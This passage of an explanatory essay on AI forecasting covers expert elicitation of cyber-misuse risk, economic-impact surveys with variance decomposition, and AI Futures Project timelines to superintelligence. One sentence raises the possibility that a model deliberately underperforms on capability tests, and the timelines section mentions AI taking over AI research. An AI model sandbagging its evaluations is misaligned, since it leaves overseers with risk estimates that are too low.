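The experts followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each had seven and a half minutes to study an exercise and make a private estimate, five to discuss it with colleagues, and two and a half to revise the estimate. The organisers then averaged the revised estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. It evidently did some of this, since one expert lowered their estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%.

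The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts finished, and the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The 40–65% range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that interpreted the exercises differently. For the second-hardest exercise, one group's final estimates were 55–60%, while both remaining estimates in the other were 33%. The first group thought such a capable system would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought isolated puzzles show little about real malware development, which is messier. Some participants felt pushed towards higher answers because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

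Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend this approach from one step of an attack to a complete model of the risk. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
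3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using historical data where possible.
4. Choose a benchmark relevant to each quantity that AI might change.
5. Have experts estimate the quantity at about five levels of that benchmark, using the IDEA protocol.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that gives a distribution for the total risk.

If 20 groups each make five attempts a year, a tenth of attempts succeed, and each success causes $3 million in damage, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If experts think that AI at some benchmark level would raise the attempts per group to eight and the success rate to 15%, the expected damage rises to $72 million. Analysts can interpolate between benchmark levels to estimate the damage for each new model without reconvening the experts, who can spend up to a month of part-time work on a single risk model.

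Matching a real model to one of the levels requires further assumptions. The experts imagine a system that solves each task up to a certain difficulty more than 90% of the time and usually fails harder ones. Real systems don't have such a clean cut-off. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 55% on 37 Cybench tasks, solving about 20. Counting five untested tasks as failures gives 20 out of 42, or 48%. The simplest conversion then assumes that the model can solve the easiest 48% of tasks, regardless of which ones it actually solved.

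### What the intervals include and omit

For each quantity and benchmark level, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions. The final interval therefore reflects each expert's uncertainty as well as the disagreement among experts.

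The experts' interval for an annual average reflects their uncertainty about the average, not the random variation from year to year. Suppose all the experts are sure that an average of ten attacks succeed per year. Their interval for that average would be very narrow, but if attacks succeed independently of one another, the actual number in a given year could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17. Similarly, "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion" is a statement about the long-run average. It doesn't mean there is a 90% chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year.

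Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total harm where rare disasters cause most of it, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately. The method leaves out some links between quantities. For example, more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed. Finally, it assumes that benchmark scores reflect an AI model's full ability. If testers failed to bring out that ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on its scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the uncertainty from this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their method.

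There is no accepted standard for judging these choices. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what that is. They also note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists. For now, the intervals are best read as a record of what a few experts believe, given the structure of the model.

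### When the test stops tracking the ability

A conditional forecast made today depends on today's understanding of the test. If robot makers learn what the 50 kitchens look like, they could build copies and practise in them until they have a robot that passes the test but would fail anywhere else. One superforecaster or expert in the METR pilot had this concern about RE-Bench, and expected some training to the test, even if unintentional, to raise scores without broadly improving skill.

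Forecasters can allow for this in advance. Ana's 30% might combine an 80% chance that a pass reflects real ability, in which case she would give her robot a 35% chance, and a 20% chance that it reflects only practice, in which case she would stay at 10%. If she later learns that several companies have built replica kitchens, she might put the two explanations at 50% each, and a pass would then justify only 22.5%. Because what forecasters would conclude from a result can change before the result arrives, organisers should repeat the question when they learn something new about the test.

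Models can also overtake benchmarks quickly. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast of Cybench scores for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low. Once models can solve the hardest exercise that experts considered, the curve has no higher levels from which to estimate risk.

Tests closer to the real activity are less vulnerable. Murray and colleagues favour uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These cost more and take longer than benchmarks, and each covers only the models available at the time. A sensible compromise would be to use benchmarks for frequent estimates and an occasional uplift study to check whether benchmark scores still indicate what the experts assumed.

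### Whether people update as they said they would

When a robot passes the kitchen test, Ana may decide that the kitchens were unusually tidy and raise her forecast only to 12%. Comparing this forecast with her recorded earlier answer would show the discrepancy, but she could still keep it at 12%.

People's stated updates are not very stable even before any result arrives. McCaslin and colleagues compared the superforecasters' one-minute answers with the more careful answers they gave two months later. For the 2030 questions, the value-of-information scores from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.03. The person who gave the 25% score had implied only 1.8% for the same question in the first round. The rushed first round may explain some of the instability, and the wording of a few questions had changed. Scores for 2050 and 2070 were much steadier overall, with a correlation of 0.99, but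 the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4 for four of the six questions.

One trial provides some evidence of how forecasters respond to a real test result. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised experiment on whether AI helps people with laboratory work in biology, and forecasters predicted the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the findings. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so the results may not fully explain the convergence.

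The same forecasters said that if a future repeat found a fivefold benefit from AI, an outbreak would be twice as likely. Such a repeat would let readers compare how far forecasters expected to change their forecasts with how far they did. A difference wouldn't prove inconsistency, because other news might have arrived in the meantime. Organisers could limit this problem by asking for the conditional forecast again just before publishing the result, and for a new unconditional forecast just after. If most forecasters moved half as far as they had said they would, readers would have reason to discount their other conditional forecasts too.

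## Forecasts conditional on a scenario, and where the variance lies

A test result shows one thing AI can do, but growth and employment depend on many abilities at once. To forecast such outcomes, researchers can condition on a scenario that covers AI's abilities in general. Comparing forecasts with and without the scenario helps separate uncertainty about how capable AI will become from uncertainty about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

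Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate these two sources of uncertainty. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

### The survey and its three scenarios

The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished and 121 met the inclusion criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region, which made little difference. Only two of the participating economists came from the study's list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

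Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, similar to those in LEAP's first round. Some examples from the scenarios follow.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Nearly all jobs that take five days | Better than every human freelancer |
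| Physical tasks | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Washes dishes as fast as people and drives wherever they can | Helps in any home or factory |
| Other work | Tops up an online grocery order | Produces high-quality novels | Writes a prize-worthy book and negotiates the contract |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios do not cover adoption, so a respondent could expect rapid progress and still think that regulation or old habits would keep most of that progress out of workplaces.

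Respondents gave an unconditional median forecast for each economic outcome and a median forecast for each scenario. For some outcomes, including GDP growth and labour force participation, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario.

The researchers checked that each respondent's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that their unconditional forecasts were consistent with their conditional ones. Respondents who failed a check could revise their answers. The researchers removed some unrevised answers and kept others. Together, these steps changed the combined forecasts very little.

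### What respondents expected

All four groups considered rapid progress the least likely. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to each scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The question asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match, so these figures share some of the ambiguity of LEAP's first-round answers. Before answering, respondents saw that earlier experts had given averages of 30%, 48% and 22%. This may have reduced the disagreement that the study was trying to measure.

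The next table gives the economists' median forecasts for the American economy. Growth is the annual average over five years. Participation is the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The brackets run from the median of the economists' 10th percentile forecasts to the median of their 90th, so they show a typical economist's uncertainty rather than the disagreement among economists.

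| | Unconditional | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% (57.3 to 65.0) | 59.3% (54.7 to 62.3) |
| Participation, start of 2050 | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) |

The economists expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth. If that lasted, the economy would be about 25% bigger by 2050 than in the unconditional forecast, but growth would still be far below the explosive rates that some technologists predict. AI experts expected more growth in the rapid scenario, with a median of 5.3% for the late 2040s and a range from 2.3% to 9.3%. Superforecasters were closer to the economists, with a median of 4.0% and a range from 1.0% to 7.0%. For participation in 2050 under rapid progress, both groups' medians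 were between 54% and 55%.

Economists' unconditional forecasts look surprisingly close to past trends, given that they put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their reasons. Electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Some economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before. Karger and colleagues add that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have anchored people to the past.

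The economists' conditional and unconditional forecasts are consistent. Weighting their median growth forecasts for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios (2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%) by the scenarios' average probabilities gives growth of about 2.5% to 2030, the same as their unconditional median.

The study also estimates how many jobs would be lost to AI under rapid progress. Economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. With today's population of roughly 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million. They warn that possible confounders keep this from being a clean estimate of AI's effect.

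Karger and colleagues emphasise that uncertainty grows under rapid progress. The typical economist's own range for growth in the years to 2030 widens from 3.0 to 4.3 points, but their range for participation in 2030 hardly changes, at 7.7 points without the condition and 7.6 with it. When the researchers pool all the economists' distributions for participation, however, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widens from 8.3 to 11.3 points. The extra uncertainty about participation therefore seems to come mostly from disagreement among economists.

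### Splitting the variance

To measure such differences for every outcome, the researchers split up the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Here it describes the spread of outcomes you would get by repeatedly picking a forecaster at random, picking a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and drawing an outcome from the forecaster's distribution for that scenario. These outcomes vary because individual forecasters are uncertain and because they disagree with each other.

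Let Y be the outcome, I the forecaster and R the scenario. The mean of all draws is m, the mean of the draws in scenario R is m_R, and the mean that forecaster I expects in scenario R is m_RI. The distance of any draw from the overall mean then has three parts:

Y − m = (Y − m_RI) + (m_RI − m_R) + (m_R − m).

Squaring this gives three squares and some cross products. The cross products average out to zero, because Y is on average equal to m_RI for a given forecaster and scenario, and m_RI is on average equal to m_R for a given scenario. With E for the average over all draws,

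V(Y) = E[(Y − m_RI)²] + E[(m_RI − m_R)²] + E[(m_R − m)²].

The last term is the variance between scenarios, and it can be split in the same way. Let a_I be the average of the scenario means m_R, weighted by forecaster I's own scenario probabilities. Then

E[(m_R − m)²] = E[(m_R − a_I)²] + E[(a_I − m)²].

The total variance therefore has four parts:

- E[(Y − m_RI)²] is each forecaster's own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario.
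- E[(m_RI − m_R)²] is disagreement about what would happen in that scenario.
- E[(m_R − a_I)²] is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur.
- E[(a_I − m)²] is disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters of growth, merging slow and moderate progress into one scenario as they do in the real analysis.

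| | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

The rapid scenario comes up in 25% of draws. Four-fifths of those draws come from A, who thinks it four times as likely as B does, so the mean for the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The mean for the merged scenario is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%, and the overall mean is 3.58%. The variance between scenarios is therefore

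0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39.

Within scenarios, the forecasters' own uncertainty contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 to the variance. Their disagreement contributes another 0.19, nearly all of it from the two-point gap between their forecasts for the rapid scenario. The total variance is 6.05, of which 89% comes from differences between scenarios and 11% from variation within them.

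A and B also disagree about how likely the rapid scenario is. Weighting the scenario means by each forecaster's probabilities gives 4.38% for A and 2.78% for B. Each is 0.80 points from the overall mean, so this disagreement contributes 0.80², or about 0.65, to the variance between scenarios. The remaining 4.74 comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

### What the experts' answers show

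The real answers are very different from this example. The table compares the example with the forecasts of all the experts, economists and AI experts together.

| Share of the variance | A and B | Growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 79.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
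| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

For growth to 2030, about 95% of the variance lies within scenarios and 5% between them. Even if the experts learned today which scenario would come true, they would be almost as unsure about growth as before. If it were the rapid scenario, they would be less sure, and the standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to almost 2 points.

The middle half of the experts' probabilities for the rapid scenario runs from 5% to 20%. These differences barely affect the growth forecasts, because average growth in the rapid scenario is only about one percentage point higher than in the merged one. An expert who raised the chance of rapid progress from 5% to 20% would expect only about 0.15 points more growth. In the example of A and B, the gap between the scenarios is more than five points.

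Disagreement among experts within scenarios makes up about half of the variance in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, compared with only 14% for 2030. Their views of the labour market therefore diverge greatly over those 20 years.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ far more than the survey answers do. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compares 14 of them, whose estimates of extra annual growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Elsewhere, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he concludes that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will advance, and less over how quickly businesses will adopt AI or how easily it can replace people.

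Several of the forecasts in Cunningham's comparison fit this view. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who get growth of about 18% a year, assume that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. The highest estimate comes from an Epoch AI model, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years, partly because he thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive.

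Other forecasts are harder to classify. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and get 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his figure. One input to the formula is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate. This share depends on how good AI is and what it costs to reorganise a business, so disputes about it are partly about AI and partly about economics.

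Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Cunningham's. In their data, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 15.5% of the variance in growth forecasts to 2030, and disagreement about the scenarios for only 0.4%. Economists in their data who give rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' distributions overlap heavily. But the ratio between the two shares of variance, about 40 to 1, depends on several choices in the analysis.

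The researchers had no 10th and 90th percentiles for slow or moderate progress, so they merged the two scenarios and calculated each person's implied forecast for the combination. If one expert expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the resulting difference in their growth forecasts therefore counts as disagreement about economics. This matters because experts disagree much more about the probability of slow progress than about that of rapid progress. The middle half of them gave slow progress anywhere from 18% to 60%. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.9% for moderate. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that separating the two scenarios would raise the share for disagreement about AI from 0.4% to about 4%, and lower the share for disagreement within scenarios to about 12%. The ratio would then be 3 to 1, which still favours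 Karger and colleagues, but much less decisively.

The analysis excluded 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question and the year, because their forecasts for the scenarios contradicted their unconditional forecasts. Suppose Ivo gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects median growth of 7% if it happens. These answers imply at least a 15% chance of growth above 7%. But his unconditional 90th percentile is 5%, which leaves only a 10% chance of growth above 5%. No beliefs about slow and moderate progress could reconcile these answers. Such contradictions are most likely from people who give rapid progress a high probability and expect it to have large effects, so excluding them probably makes the scenarios look less important than they are.

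**Capped answers.** The analysis counts any growth forecast above 10% a year as 10%, so that a few extreme forecasts don't dominate the variance. Some experts forecast much faster growth than that, and at least a quarter of the AI experts gave a median of 10% or more for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. The cap makes the difference between scenarios look smaller, but it can reduce disagreement within a scenario even more. If nine people expect 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and one expects 30%, capping the 30% forecast at 10% cuts their variance by a factor of about 17. So removing the cap wouldn't necessarily help Cunningham's case.

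Two forecasters given the same rapid-progress scenario may imagine different mixes of AI abilities, and the analysis would then count the difference between their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small. Most respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

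The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not in the 20 years after. Two economists may both imagine slow progress until 2030, after which one expects machines to match people at everything by 2040 and the other expects little further change. They would give very different forecasts of participation in 2050, and the analysis would attribute the whole difference to economics. Experts do disagree about that period, and the roughly 40% chance that LEAP's panel will recognise AGI by 2050 is compatible with many of them expecting it and many not. The large share of disagreement within scenarios for 2050 could therefore be about AI, economics or both.

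The size of the growth forecasts is better evidence against Cunningham than the variance shares are. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. Economists told to assume this still expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, while Korinek and Suh's model gives about 18% once machines can do everything. The rapid scenario leaves a few jobs to people, and those could hold back the whole economy. But economists and model-builders clearly disagree about how much, and that is a disagreement about economics.

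Cunningham may still be right about the forecasts he compared. No group in the survey had a median near 30%, so the survey included few people who make such forecasts. Researchers could test his claim more directly by asking respondents what AI will be able to do in 2045 and what participation would be in 2050 at each level of capability.

### LEAP's answers to the same questions

In February 2026 LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey. Its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in the original study, but their unconditional forecast of growth to 2030 was the same, at 2.5%. Although the respondents were different people, we would expect the same growth forecast if most economists think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth.

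LEAP also included computer scientists, whom the original study had not surveyed as a separate group. They expected much larger effects from the rapid-progress scenario than LEAP's economists did. Their median forecast for growth to 2030 was 5.0%, compared with the economists' 3.0%. Their median for participation in 2050 was 50%, with the middle half of answers between 30% and 57%. The economists' median was 55%, with the middle half between 47% and about 60%.

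*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier analysis of LEAP's forecasts, found a more even split, with 49% of the variance coming from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between them. These figures cover all the questions in the first three rounds for which experts gave a range, such as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. They don't separate views about AI's capabilities from views about the consequences of those capabilities, so they can't settle the dispute with Cunningham.

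In the economic study, experts' own uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variance for growth to 2030 and 48% for participation in 2050, counting uncertainty both within and between scenarios. LEAP's even split is much closer to the second figure. This is probably because growth over five years has a long and fairly stable record that gives experts a similar starting point, while many of LEAP's questions have no such record. In one question, experts forecast how much of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The top quarter expected more than half, and the bottom quarter less than 10%.

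If a reader knew which expert's forecast to trust, the standard deviation for growth to 2030 would fall only from 1.5 to about 1.4 points on average. For participation in 2050, it would fall from 6.8 to about 4.8.

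## Forecasts that run through a chain of milestones

A forecaster who can't directly predict when a distant milestone will be reached may be able to predict a nearer one and then estimate the time between them. The AI Futures Project makes the best-known forecasts of this kind. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The project has since revised its dates several times, first later and then earlier.

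### The milestones

The project avoids the term AGI and uses a series of narrower milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All the company's AI research, with judgement as good as its best researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |
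| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | The same tasks, beating the best humans by twice as much as they beat the median professional |

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

In 2025 the project used a more demanding coding milestone, the superhuman coder. According to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these systems as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its top coder. Coding is part of AI research, so the superhuman coder cannot arrive after SAR. Forecasting the gap between the two, which can't be negative, prevents the kind of contradiction ESPAI found between HLMI and FAOL.

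### Turning a time horizon into a date

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when the Automated Coder (AC) milestone will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a length that the forecaster thinks corresponds to full automation of coding.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, assumed that the horizon doubled every four months and that AC required a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's estimate at the time was 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, or about three and a half years at a constant rate.

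Kokotajlo has also wondered whether one month would be enough or whether AC might need 100 years. The next table shows how long the trend would take to reach each of these lengths, both at a constant rate and if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon required for AC | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
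| One year | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 100 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |

The last column shows a superexponential trend, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years. The choice of threshold therefore matters much less. The project prefers this type of trend because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length.

The full model relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than to calendar time. AC arrives later if shortages of chips, investment or energy slow the growth of effective compute, and sooner if AI speeds up AI research. The model runs many simulations with different values for these inputs to produce a distribution of dates.

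The time from AC to SAR depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Three inputs determine how long this takes: how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves. Faster coding helps less and less once the company has no spare chips to run experiments on.

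After SAR, better AI researchers can build even better ones, but new ideas also become harder to find. If only research taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last, using the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would instead take less time than the last, which could produce an intelligence explosion within months.

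### How uncertainty builds up

Suppose Jonas expects someone to build a robot hand that can handle any kitchen object, and then to use it in a complete kitchen robot. For each step he gives a median of two years and a 10% chance of more than six. He uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The total wait is then

T = 2 × exp(0.86 × Z₁) + 2 × exp(0.86 × Z₂),

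where Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal variables, and 0.86 is ln 3 divided by 1.28, the distance from the median to the 90th percentile of a bell curve.

If the gaps are independent, the median of the total is 4.66 years, longer than the four years found by adding the two medians. Each gap can be at most two years shorter than its median but many years longer, so one long delay often outweighs a quick result on the other step.

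The gaps may not be independent. If robotics is harder than Jonas thinks, both steps will probably take longer. The table shows the effect of different correlations between the logarithms of the gaps.

| Correlation | Chance of 2 years or less | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3% | 4.91 years | 9.7 years | 2.4% |
| 0 | 9% | 4.66 years | 10.7 years | 3.6% |
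| 0.5 | 15% | 4.35 years | 11.4 years | 5.0% |
| 1 | 21% | 4.00 years | 12.0 years | 6.2% |

A positive correlation makes both very short and very long waits more likely. It also brings the median closer to four years, so someone who looked only at the median might miss the larger risk of a long delay. Adding the two 90th percentiles gives 12 years, which is the 90th percentile of the total wait only if the gaps are perfectly correlated.

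In the AI Futures Project's model, the time until AC arrives is positively correlated with the time the later steps take. Doublings shorten at least as fast as in the central case of the AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation should be positive, because if AC takes a long time to arrive, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then, and the later steps could be very fast. A negative correlation would narrow the range of dates for ASI.

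The same arithmetic applies to scenarios. The single most likely length for each of Jonas's gaps is just under a year. In a scenario where each gap lasted that long, the robot would arrive in 1.9 years, but Jonas gives it only about an 8% chance of arriving that soon. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, AI 2027 was built around the most likely year for automated coding, and Kokotajlo's own timelines were longer than 2027 when the project published it.

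*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that running the model once with every input at its median can give a significantly different date from the median of all the simulations. It distinguishes both from the team's "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which members adjust the model's output for factors the model leaves out.

### The revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

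According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the AI 2027 scenario has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. These dates are not the team's medians. Lifland's model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he suspected it had unknown flaws and set his own median at 2030.

The December 2025 model moved the superhuman coder to December 2031, using Lifland's median inputs. The most comparable version of the old model had given January 2027. The project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

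- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had inflated the speed-up.
- About one year came from including the computing power needed for experiments.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from changes to other inputs, mostly those governing the time horizon.

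Most of the shift was therefore a correction to the model and not a response to slower progress.

The next table gives all-things-considered medians for AC.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

New evidence played a larger part in the April revision. METR had updated its measurements, and three new models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That cut was based on his judgement of what the evidence meant, not on a METR measurement.

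In August, the project added two other ways to forecast when AC will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that AC would correspond to 20x. With these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

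The estimate of current uplift was very uncertain. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was biased downwards, and a survey in which Anthropic employees reported an average of 4x. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x would delay AC by about a year, to May 2029.

The three authors' ranges differed even more than their medians. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for AC were January 2027 and April 2030, Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070, and Halstead's were January 2027 and January 2050. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

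Press reports on the December model often mixed forecasts of different milestones by different people. The Independent placed Kokotajlo's "around 2030" next to a 2034 date for superintelligence, presenting them as part of a delayed "doom timeline". In Japan, 一色 (2026) asked in the headline *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* whether AGI would come in 2031, but explained in the article that the model's May 2031 date was for automated coding. The AI Futures Project responded by listing articles that it said contained substantial errors, including The Independent's.

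### The November 2026 update

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so progress was roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

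Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded with new estimates for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
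| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations from the existing model that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

All the authors now expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. These dates are for SAR, so they cannot simply be added to the table of AC medians.

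The methods agree fairly closely, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the team more than any other source. METR thought the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If it were 1.3x and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, the effect of AI would be only about 1.24x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why METR's estimate might be too high: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also noted that further automation could make its estimate too low.

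Outsiders cannot easily judge these possibilities because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The February 2027 estimate is the least convincing of the five. It relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and a surprise that large may mean that the model is wrong, in which case filtering its simulations won't help. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the estimated date moved later.

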